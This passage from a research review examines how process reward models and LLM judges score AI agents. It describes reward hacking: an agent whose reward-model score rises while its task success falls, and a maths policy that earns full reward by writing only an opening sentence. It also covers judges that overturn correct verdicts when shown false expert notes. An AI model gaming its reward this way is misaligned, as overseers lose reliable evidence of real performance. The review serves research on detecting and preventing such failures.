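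On the longest quarter of trajectories in each of the four sets, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. The modest first-error scores matter beyond that one step because, under the propagation rule, a judge that misplaces the first error may also mislabel the steps that follow.

Training can close part of the gap. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 800 of the trajectories, rewarding it for matching the human labels. Its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Some of what it learned may be labelling conventions, such as what counts as neutral, and some may be specific to the tasks, if both sets contained attempts at the same tasks.

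### Wrong results without an error message

A judge that reads only the transcript can catch only the errors that the transcript shows. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied agents that analyse data by writing code, running it and reading the output. They found that general PRMs were both too lenient and too strict in this setting.

The process reward models (PRMs) were too lenient with silent errors, where the code runs without an error message but the result is wrong. In one example, the agent says it has drawn a map with a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around proposed roads, and the program reports that it saved the image. The zone isn't on the map, yet the PRM approved the step. The PRMs were also too strict with exploration. An agent that hasn't seen a file may guess a column name, get an error message and learn from it what the file contains. The PRMs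 gave such steps low scores even in attempts that went on to reach the right answer.

For this work, Qiu and colleagues built DataPRM, a PRM with only 4 billion parameters that works like an agent itself. Before scoring a step, it can write code, open the data files, and ask other models about documents and images. A correct step scores 1, an error from which the agent can't recover scores 0, and a correctable error, such as bad syntax or a wrong file path, scores 0.5. Fan and colleagues found that bad syntax often caused the first error in their web-research tasks, so the same failed command can get the lowest label in one data set and half credit in another.

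DataPRM was trained on more than 7,000 examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the steps, guided by human-checked examples of typical errors. In 100 spot checks, people agreed with 86% of the scores.

In the main test, a large Qwen model made 4, 8 or 16 attempts at each task in DABStep, a benchmark of multi-step data-analysis questions, and each PRM picked one attempt. The table gives the percentage of tasks where the chosen answer was right.

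| Method of choosing | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen mathematics PRM, 7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen mathematics PRM, 72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM, 32B | 32.7 | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| DataPRM variant that only reads | 33.8 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| DataPRM variant that also runs code on the data | 36.7 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Full DataPRM, with half credit | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

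The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM, the consensus-filtered model that beat majority voting in mathematics, did worse here as it had more attempts to choose from. A larger pool gives a faulty scorer more chances to score a wrong attempt highly. Qiu and colleagues report that DataPRM improved on the unaided agent by 11.28%, apparently in percentage points. If so, a single attempt succeeded about 30% of the time, and letting the mathematics PRM choose among sixteen attempts was worse than picking one at random.

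Checking against the environment helped most when there were few attempts to choose from. The variant that runs code over several turns beat the variant that only reads by 2.9 points with 4 attempts, 1.3 with 8 and 0.9 with 16, the last a difference of four of DABStep's 450 tasks. Giving half credit for correctable errors added another 0.4 to 1.8 points. Qiu and colleagues call interaction with the environment critical, and with 4 attempts it accounted for most of DataPRM's lead over the best general PRM. With 8 or 16 attempts it accounted for no more than about a fifth, and the variant that only reads beat all the general PRMs at every number of attempts. Best-of-N results may understate the benefit of interaction, as they did in mathematics.

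Filtering the training data helped in mathematics but made little difference here. Qiu and colleagues tried three filters. One raised the score by 0.9 points with 4 attempts, but all three lowered it by 0.9 to 1.6 points with 16. The researchers suggest that filtering removed useful variety along with the errors.

A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on a reward that was half final result and half average step score beat an agent trained only on the final result on two other data-analysis tests. The result-only agent stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its outputs became less varied, while the other kept improving.

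*AdaPRA* (2026) later used DataPRM to supervise agents live as they trained machine-learning models, for up to several hours per attempt. DataPRM gave most of its zeros for errors in the code or the analysis, including scripts that failed to run and references to files that didn't exist. By its own rules, many such errors should earn half credit if the agent can correct them. It gave other zeros because the agent had already tried the same approach in an earlier attempt. Qiu and colleagues had left model training out of their work, so DataPRM's tolerance of exploration may not have carried over to these tasks.

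### Judges that find the evidence and overrule it

Access to the environment helps only if the judge acts on what it finds. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four language models tools to inspect files, query databases, run code or search the web, and asked them whether an agent had completed its task. The tasks ranged from database work to software repair, and automatic checks or benchmark labels supplied the correct answers. Each judge gave its verdict three times, and the study used the majority verdict.

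Brown and colleagues then repeated the test, adding one sentence to the judge's instructions to tell it that a domain expert had already reviewed the trajectory and reached a confident verdict. This verdict was always the opposite of the judge's own earlier one, so it was wrong whenever the judge had been right.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note, % | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy with false notes, % |
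|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1 | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8 |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate. The paper's abstract reports an effect of up to 40%, but the range across sets of tasks was wider, from 3% for Sonnet on software repair to 77% for Qwen on database tasks, a figure based on only 47 verdicts. Sonnet's low total also makes it look somewhat better than it is. It had produced the trajectories for the software-repair and terminal tasks, and Brown and colleagues note that it may favour its own work.

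One of the tasks was to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the agent with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent in deference to the expert. A panel of three language models, including Opus 4.7, classified the overturned verdicts. By the panel's count, the judge reached the right conclusion and then dropped it in 75% of Opus's overturned verdicts and 67% of Sonnet's. The other two judges more often cut their search short or invented a reason.

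The Claude models changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated for longer. That may be because difficult cases take longer, but it suggests that more tool calls alone won't solve the problem. Even a hedged remark from someone who claimed only to have skimmed the trajectory overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, against 31% for the confident expert in the same comparison.

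The simplest remedy, a line telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts, worked best. It cut harmful reversals for Sonnet from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the rate at which the note led the judge to correct a mistake, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the line knowing what kind of note to expect, so it may work less well against other hints.

All these verdicts concern whole trajectories. Each combines many requirements, so the judge has room to declare one unmet on a debatable reading. Judging a single step often leaves less room, since the judge may only need to check, for example, whether a command inserted 200 rows. But step judges routinely see earlier verdicts. DataPRM receives its own previous scores and explanations with each new step, to keep its scoring consistent, and Fan and colleagues' propagation rule requires an earlier −1 to influence later labels. One early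 mistake could then bias later verdicts, as the false note did. In a separate test, Brown and colleagues asked Sonnet which kinds of error a failed trajectory contained. A note attributed to an expert made it add 80% of the kinds it had left unmarked, and a note attributed to an earlier LLM judge made it add 38%.

An agent's own account of its work can sway a judge too, as *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found.

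### Padding and wrong arguments

Judges of written answers sometimes prefer the longer one even if the extra text adds nothing. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a way to test for this bias in judges that compare agent trajectories. It starts from a correct trajectory and damages a copy, so the right choice is known without human labels. Adding needless repeats of steps to the copy tests whether the judge prefers length. Changing a value in a tool call, such as the city in a weather request, tests whether the judge notices a wrong argument. The judge sees each pair in both orders, to separate these errors from a tendency to choose whichever trajectory comes first.

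KC reports no results for agents, however. The published measurements cover written answers and a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, with only ten source answers per language. These figures are weak evidence of how judges treat long trajectories. Fan and colleagues found that judges become less accurate on long trajectories, but did not show that they favour length.

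The two tests would also apply differently to step scoring. A wrong argument is in a single tool call, so a judge that misses it when comparing trajectories would probably miss it when scoring that step. A preference for longer trajectories has no direct equivalent when scoring a single step, though a judge could still favour long-winded reasoning within it.

### Defects that span several turns

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the quality checks on their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of simulated conversations, people found nine recurring problems and the automated checks caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the checks flagged none.

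The records show that the LLM judge could see defects, but its scores and notes didn't affect which conversations passed. It scored each conversation on the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The final check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and none of those notes led to a failure.

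The three scoring categories were also too narrow. Of the 125 notes, 114 described trouble with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge filed 113 of these under brand voice because it had no better category. Zhang and colleagues found that half of the 30 recurring problems people identified fell outside the three categories. The notes record possible problems the judge flagged, and people didn't verify each one, so they don't establish the judge's true detection rate.

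The judge did better with problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than with problems that required comparing turns. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. Judging the agent's response requires checking the allergy against items chosen earlier.

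A step scorer would have the same difficulty if it read only the current reply. PRMs usually receive the history too, so they could catch such defects if their training labels cover them. The disconnected final check is a fault in one company's software and does not arise when training uses the step score directly as the reward. The missing categories are a more general danger, because a judge that follows a rubric about tone may give a good score to a polite but unsafe step.

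Human annotators also missed defects. When two annotators independently reviewed 80 of the company's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They disagreed on eight, and in seven of those one annotator had caught a real defect the other overlooked.

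## AgentPRM: exploiting a learned reward model in household tasks

Comparing a judge's labels with human labels shows how often the judge errs, but not what an agent learns from those errors in training. Choudhury used a method called AgentPRM to train agents in the household game from the mug example. The method fits a PRM to the results of the agent's own attempts, then trains the agent to raise the PRM's score. The agent improved a great deal over three rounds, but in a separate run the PRM's score kept rising while the agent completed fewer and fewer tasks.

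### Three stages

The policy and the PRM both start from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model. The policy first learns to play by imitating example trajectories, then goes through rounds of three stages each.

In the first stage, the current policy plays the training games, several times each. The state at any turn is the whole history of commands and replies. For each state *s* and action *a*, AgentPRM finds all the attempts that took that action in that state, and averages what they earned from then on:

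target(s, a) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one turn later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Only the turn that completes the task earns a reward in this game, so a success *n* turns later contributes γⁿ and a failure contributes nothing. Suppose four attempts opened the microwave at the same point, and two finished the task four turns later, one finished six turns later and one never did. With γ at 0.95, the target is (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.74 + 0) / 4, or about 0.59. AgentPRM then rescales all the targets to lie between 0 and 1.

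This kind of rollout label takes little compute because AgentPRM reuses whole attempts that happen to share a beginning, whereas the mathematics researchers restarted the model eight or sixteen times from each step. Two attempts stop matching as soon as they differ in one action, so late in a game many targets are probably computed from a single attempt. Such a target spreads one final result over all the steps that led to it, much as an outcome reward does.

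The second stage trains the PRM to predict the targets, with the loss

−[target × log(score) + (1 − target) × log(1 − score)]

which is smallest when the score equals the target. The score is thus an estimate of future success, not approval of the step as such. The PRM also gives its score before the game replies. That should help with the empty drawer, because a PRM that has learned from many kitchens can estimate what opening a drawer is worth on average, even if the target from one particular kitchen penalises it.

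In the third stage, the policy generates two responses to the same state and the PRM ranks them. Training then makes the higher-ranked response more probable relative to the other, a method called online direct preference optimisation. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one from the previous round.

The policy trains on states from the attempts recorded in the first stage, so it doesn't play the game while it learns. If the PRM scores a useless command highly, the game's output can't correct the score until the next round.

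### Three rounds of improvement

Choudhury tested each policy on games it hadn't trained on, with a limit of 30 actions. The last column of the table shows each policy's results when it wrote 16 responses at each turn and a PRM picked one.

| Policy | Success alone, % | Success with a PRM picking, % |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first round | 64.9 | 67.9 |
| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |
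| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model at the time, succeeded in 76.1% of the games with the same prompt but no training on them. The percentages fit a test set of 134 games, so the third round added only three successes to the second round's 115. It is unclear how much data the gains required, because the description of the experiment gives 10,000 rollouts per round, but a later comparison attributes the same results to 70,000 rollouts.

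Choudhury says that success levels off within each round because the policy starts to exploit the PRM outside the range of its training data. That can't fully explain the first round, because the policy it produced still gained ten points when the same PRM picked among its responses. Training had therefore left much of the PRM's useful information unused. With the PRM unchanged, first-round success also rose to 82% when half of the training states came from an expert's attempts, and to 84% when a prompt encouraged the policy to try different strategies during training.

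### The score rises and success falls

For the hacking experiment, Choudhury trained a PRM on 10,000 rollouts and then trained the policy against it. The success rate reached 82%, began to fall after 400 training steps, and ended at 70%, while the process score on validation data rose throughout. The game has two test sets, of 139 and 134 tasks, and the drop amounts to about 16 tasks on either one. That is probably too many to be chance, though the experiment was a single run.

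The curve shows that the PRM's score diverged from the task results, but Choudhury doesn't describe what the policy was doing by the end. The policy may have repeated useless commands or written reasoning that the PRM overrated.

Anyone who watched only the process score would have kept training. The remedy is easy in this game because a program can check whether the mug is in the cabinet, and AgentPRM returns the policy that does best on validation games. Many agent tasks have no such simple check, and Choudhury leaves open how to detect the problem reliably without measuring success.

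### Too few rollouts, or too much drift

Choudhury's two explanations for reward hacking are drift and a shortage of rollouts. The game has 3,257 training tasks. If rollouts are spread evenly, 10,000 give about three attempts per task and 70,000 give about 21. With three attempts, a step can easily look good or bad by chance.

The experiment was meant to limit drift and compare the two amounts of data. But Choudhury reports the process score and success together only for the smaller amount. The explanation is plausible, but it is untested because the paper gives no matching curve for 70,000 rollouts.

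Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, give a similar division in exact terms. They split the error of a PRM that estimates future success into two parts:

PRM score − new policy's chance = (PRM score − old policy's chance) + (old policy's chance − new policy's chance)

The old policy is the one that produced the training rollouts. For example, the PRM might score a step at 0.8 when the old policy succeeds from there 70% of the time and the new policy 50%. The total error is then 0.3, of which 0.1 comes from the PRM and 0.2 from the change of policy. More rollouts can reduce only the PRM's error. Policy drift can increase both errors, because the new policy may reach steps unlike those in the PRM's training data and may be better or worse than the old policy at finishing the task from them.

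Even a modest error can matter once training begins. Agrawal and colleagues use a standard result about training with a KL penalty of weight β, which gives the policy that training would reach if it could optimise perfectly:

new probability of a step ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose the old policy goes to the microwave 90% of the time and opens another drawer 10% of the time, and the PRM wrongly scores the drawer 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the exponential multiplies the drawer's odds by e², about 7.4, and its probability rises from 10% to 45%. With β at 0.05, it rises to 86%. A larger β would limit this increase, but it would equally limit the increase for a better step that the PRM had correctly scored higher.

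The penalty may therefore fail to separate good drift from bad. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 for policies trained against an LLM judge. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a reasoning model closer to its reference policy during training on fixed data could worsen reward hacking when the model later trained on its own outputs.

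### Retraining on fresh rollouts

AgentPRM's main defence is to repeat the three stages. After each round, the new policy plays the games again, and its attempts provide the data for a new PRM. If the policy has learned to open useless drawers, those attempts now fail or take longer, and the targets for opening drawers fall. The new PRM also estimates the current policy's chances of success instead of an outdated policy's.

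Choudhury attributes the gains after the first round to retraining. Most of the second round's improvement came within 150 training steps, earlier than in the first, perhaps because the second PRM had more successful attempts to learn from. No run used one fixed PRM for the same number of training steps, so the results don't separate the benefit of fresh data from that of longer training. Choudhury suspects that the small model's capacity limited the third round.

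Evidence from chat models suggests that retraining the reward model reduces the problem but does not end it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training. In each round, a policy wrote answers, a large "gold" reward model compared them in place of people, and a smaller reward model learned from the comparisons. The smaller model became harder to exploit with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting tested.

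Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was robust, while policies that continued from a previous round, as AgentPRM's do, often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. They also got by far the best results by pooling the data from all rounds, but this may not suit a PRM that estimates future success. A preference between two chat answers stays valid when the policy changes, but a target from an early round records how often a weaker agent finished the task, so mixing it with later targets would make the estimate less accurate.

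### Help from a reference policy

Choudhury's other remedy is for developers who can afford only 10,000 rollouts but already have a policy that works moderately well. In the experiment this reference policy succeeded in 65% of games. AgentPRM mixes its judgement into the target:

new target = (1 − α) × old target + α × reference advantage

The reference advantage is the immediate reward plus the change in the reference policy's estimated chance of success after the action, with the later estimate discounted by γ. If the action raises that chance from 40% to 60%, the advantage is about +0.2. At α = 0 the reference has no influence, and at α = 1 the agent learns only from the reference's estimates, which amounts to imitation learning. Using the change in estimates this way is related to potential-based shaping.

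Without the reference policy, the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. With α at 0.5, the success rate rose steadily for 700 training steps and reached 82%, well above that of the reference policy.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the estimates of the reference's prospects came from another 70,000 rollouts. Some or all of the stability may come from this extra data, as Choudhury's explanation implies. The early fall is also weaker evidence about reward hacking than the drop from 82% to 70%. Choudhury attributes it to noise in the PRM, and reports no process score that rose while success fell. Noise in the score can make a policy worse even if the policy isn't exploiting a systematic error.

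### Why the ensemble gave no warning

Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to detect reward hacking without measuring success. Choudhury presumably hoped that a policy exploiting one model's mistakes would score badly with the others. Instead, the scores from all the models rose during training. Choudhury reports this in one sentence, without giving the number of models, their scores or how far they disagreed.

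A rise in every score doesn't show that training is failing, because scores also rise when the agent really is improving. The ensemble's scores kept rising when success began to fall, but the models may still have disagreed more about particular steps. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that as a policy trained against one reward model, reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the summaries it wrote. Choudhury's result rules out the average score as a warning, but the spread between scores could still be one.

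The models had little chance to differ because they learned from the same policy's attempts with the same kind of target, and presumably started from the same language model. Splitting 10,000 rollouts five ways also leaves each model only 2,000, fewer than the number of training games. This would have worsened the shortage that Choudhury already suspected.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a formula that shows how much shared errors limit an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance σ², and the average correlation between those errors is ρ, then

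variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts the variance only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In one test, four judges were worth about as much as 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement among PRMs can't reveal the part of their error that they share. If three PRMs all give opening a useless drawer a score of 0.9, their scores are the same as they would be if the action deserved 0.9. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that scores can't identify an error shared by all the models without outside evidence or further assumptions. For an agent, the final result of the task is one source of outside evidence.

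### The minimum and the penalty for disagreement

An ensemble can also supply the reward during training, though Choudhury didn't test this. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus λ times the variance. The last two are cautious because they lower the reward where the models' scores differ.

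Suppose an agent is holding the mug, and three PRMs score its next step. Only two of them might overrate opening another drawer, or all three might.

| Combined score | Go to the microwave (0.60, 0.65, 0.70) | Open a drawer, separate errors (0.90, 0.90, 0.30) | Open a drawer, shared error (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Average − variance (λ = 1) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

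The drawer ranks first under the average in both cases. The microwave ranks first under the minimum and the penalty in the first case, but both methods fail in the second. The penalty's result also depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, the drawer would score 0.66 and rank first again.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one formula:

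cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−score / β))

A very large β gives the average and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2β. The rules therefore differ in how much weight they give the model with the lowest score, and none of them adds information that the models lack.

Coste and colleagues got encouraging results with chat models. They trained five small reward models on preferences from a larger "gold" model, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. When the reward models only selected among finished answers, using the minimum score or penalising variance prevented overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, these two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty (weight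 0.01) to stop it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

Labels reversed at random are a mild test, however, because they don't consistently favour one kind of answer. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found several patterns that every member of an ensemble rewarded. About 8% of the answers in one data set were lists, but after training against the ensemble the policy wrote lists about half the time. In another task the summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

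Ensembles worked better when their members differed more. Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from models with separate pretraining runs and others from models that differed only in the final stage of training. With the largest reward models and scores averaged within each ensemble, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat an untuned policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it.

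The AgentPRM paper suggests that the members of an ensemble disagree mainly on cases near the boundary between good and bad in their training data. Far from that data, they may all extend the same pattern and agree on a wrong answer. A policy that drifts far enough can therefore reach cases where disagreement no longer reveals the error.

Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be on the same scale. Reward models trained on comparisons can differ by an arbitrary amount for each prompt, and Eisenstein and colleagues changed the training loss to prevent this. AgentPRM avoids the problem because all its targets lie between 0 and 1. The minimum could still discourage a new and useful strategy if one poorly trained model underrates it.

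### Ensembles of process reward models

The experiments with chat and summaries score whole answers, but Qiao and colleagues tested an ensemble of PRMs on steps of reasoning about images. Their scoring heads share one language model, and each head has a fixed random component to keep the scores from becoming identical. Another small network learns which heads are most reliable for a given step. The method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−score / β), which shifts weight toward the lower scores.

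This improved the estimates of future success. The average Brier score, the mean squared gap between the predicted chance and the measured success rate, fell from 0.209 for an ordinary PRM to 0.173. When picking among 16 answers, the ensemble was right 56.5% of the time on average, against 55.0% for the ordinary PRM. Without the shift toward lower scores, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the four test sets. The gains are small but consistent, and Qiao and colleagues did not train a policy against the ensemble. They were also correcting scores that were too high because a weaker model was continuing from the steps. In AgentPRM the policy usually gets stronger from round to round, so an old PRM may underrate it, and lowering the scores further could make that error worse.

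Afrin and Shihab found less support for conservative scoring rules in a test on school mathematics. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five judges chose among them. The minimum and the variance-based rules selected a correct answer for 13 problems and the plain average for 12, too small a difference to be meaningful. Ensembles did reduce the judges' overestimation of the chosen answers. Since only 3% of the model's answers were correct, the test had little power to distinguish the rules.

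A stricter rule gives no reward when the models disagree too much. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) uses this rule to train a system that designs image-generation pipelines. Its reward models, much like Choudhury's, learned from different splits of the data. For a household agent, the rule would remove the reward for a drawer that only some PRMs overrate, but also for any unfamiliar step that turned out to be useful. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises answers that are unusual for the policy, whether or not the reward models disagree. This addresses the case where they all make the same mistake far from their training data, but it also penalises useful answers that are unusual.

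None of these studies trained a tool-using agent against a cautious ensemble of PRMs. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) estimates how unsure a judge is about each step in mathematics, but leaves using those estimates against reward hacking to future work.

Disagreement may be more useful for deciding where to collect new labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses the spread between several scoring heads as one measure of a PRM's uncertainty about a step. In AgentPRM, a developer could focus the next round's rollouts on the states where the PRMs disagree most, and use the game's outcomes to determine which of them is right. Some rollouts would still have to start from states where the PRMs agree, because they may all make the same error there.

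## Mathematics models trained on step scores alone

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) isolates what a policy learns when a PRM supplies the whole reward. The policy writes solutions to mathematics problems, with no tools and no environment that reacts to it, so it isn't an agent. Tiwari and colleagues recorded whether the final answers were right but didn't use this in training, whereas Choudhury's agents went back to the game between rounds, and the results influenced the next PRM.

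### Altering finished solutions

Before training anything, the researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs on fixed text. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, while the consensus-filtered Qwen PRM looks for the first error. GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, four that change only the wording or order and four that break the reasoning or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

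| Change to the solution or question | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Sentences reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question substituted | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
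| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording a solution hardly changed either PRM's scores, so both passed the style tests. The results on broken reasoning are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised unrelated questions, with most score changes near −0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely missed them. But the table shows the Qwen PRM reacting more strongly. The paper also gives Skywork an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which is hard to reconcile with most changes being near −0.8. Similarly, one caption describes the Qwen PRM as missing unfounded assumptions, although they lowered its score by 0.78 on average.

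Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. If the table is right, this conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, because a pure fluency detector wouldn't react to a changed number in the question.

### High scores and no right answers

The policy in the training runs was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students that has 30 problems a year. In one run, the reward was the score that a smaller Skywork PRM, also with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the last step. In the other, it was the lowest score that the same Qwen PRM as before gave any step.

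With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's entire answer to every problem was "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The opening sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that looks for mistakes has nothing to penalise, but any mathematics after it could introduce one. If a weak policy gets each step right 80% of the time, a ten-step solution is free of errors only about 11% of the time. The policy therefore does best under this reward by stopping after the opening sentence. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so once every attempt earns the same 1.0, the policy gets no reward signal to change.

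*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported policies collapsing into answers such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or into empty responses. The paper attributes this to most PRMs scoring a step without access to what follows it, so they can't take into account that the solution ends there. "Thank you" isn't a false statement, and the PRM has no information about whether a proof follows it.

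In their survey, Zheng and colleagues warn that policies trained on PRM scores may write long but empty steps. The Qwen run ended with a short step, so a length limit would not have prevented that outcome, but a simple check for a final answer would have. Fan and colleagues' labels showed that agents that give up early can also score well.

### How much of the gain was style

In the Skywork run, the policy was still writing mathematics. Its solutions might have improved without reaching the right answer, or they might only have adopted wording that the PRM scored highly. To find out which, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't seen in training, and then rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. If the reward came from the reasoning, the rephrased solutions should have kept it.

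The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472. So the wording accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

of the gain.

The remaining 57% survived the rephrasing, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because a rephrased solution keeps its length, order and choice of steps, all of which a policy can exploit. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so most of that 57% was probably undeserved too. The 43% is better read as the part of the undeserved reward that this one test could detect. Tiwari and colleagues don't report rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions, which would have shown how much the rewording itself lowers scores.

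This would have been hard to predict from the tests on fixed text. Rephrasing lowered the Skywork PRM's scores by 0.02 on average in those tests, but by 0.169 on the trained policy's solutions. Part of the difference may come from the size of the PRM, because the first figure is for the 7-billion-parameter version and the second is for the smaller one. The fixed solutions also came from models that had never trained against a Skywork PRM, so phrases that the PRM scores too highly may be rare in those solutions but common after training.

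The Qwen PRM allows a cleaner comparison because both experiments used the same model. Its scores changed less than the other model's under most changes of style and, according to the table, it penalized false assumptions and wrong numbers more. A policy still needed fewer than 100 steps to find a sentence that received the maximum score. None of the eight alterations tested a solution that simply stops. The closest was removing the question, which lowered the Qwen PRM's score by only 0.07. This small drop may indicate that the score depended little on whether the solution answered anything.

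Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining PRMs that fail in different ways, although they didn't train a policy against such a combination. Doing so might have helped here, because a PRM that estimates the chance of success has no obvious reason to give the maximum score to an opening sentence that leaves the problem as hard as before.

### Stronger policies and easier problems

A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to solve AIME problems. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy sometimes does, so a policy that almost never produces a correct solution can raise its score only by sounding right. The PRMs therefore may not be the only cause of the flat accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeatedly failed to improve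 their AIME results. It also describes a counterexample, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after about 10,000 updates. Tiwari and colleagues didn't train their policy on correct answers for comparison, so their runs can't show what it was capable of learning.

The policy's weakness can't explain the rising reward. A sound PRM would have kept giving low scores to solutions that stayed wrong. The two runs also don't show which kind of PRM is safer, because the PRMs differed in size, in training and in how their step scores became a reward.

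Cheng and colleagues tested PRM scores under more favorable conditions. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 problems of medium and high difficulty from the MATH data set. They also trained their own PRM on the human labels of PRM800K, and it scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the PRM that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the same labels. At first the policy learned mathematics from PRM scores alone. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's average score on five tests rose from 39.5 to 48.3, the same gain as with checked final answers. (The paper prints 49.3, but its five test results average 48.3.) These figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, before the PRM's reward shot up at step 270 and the share of correct answers collapsed. The researchers saw this collapse in every run that relied on the PRM alone and called it inevitable.

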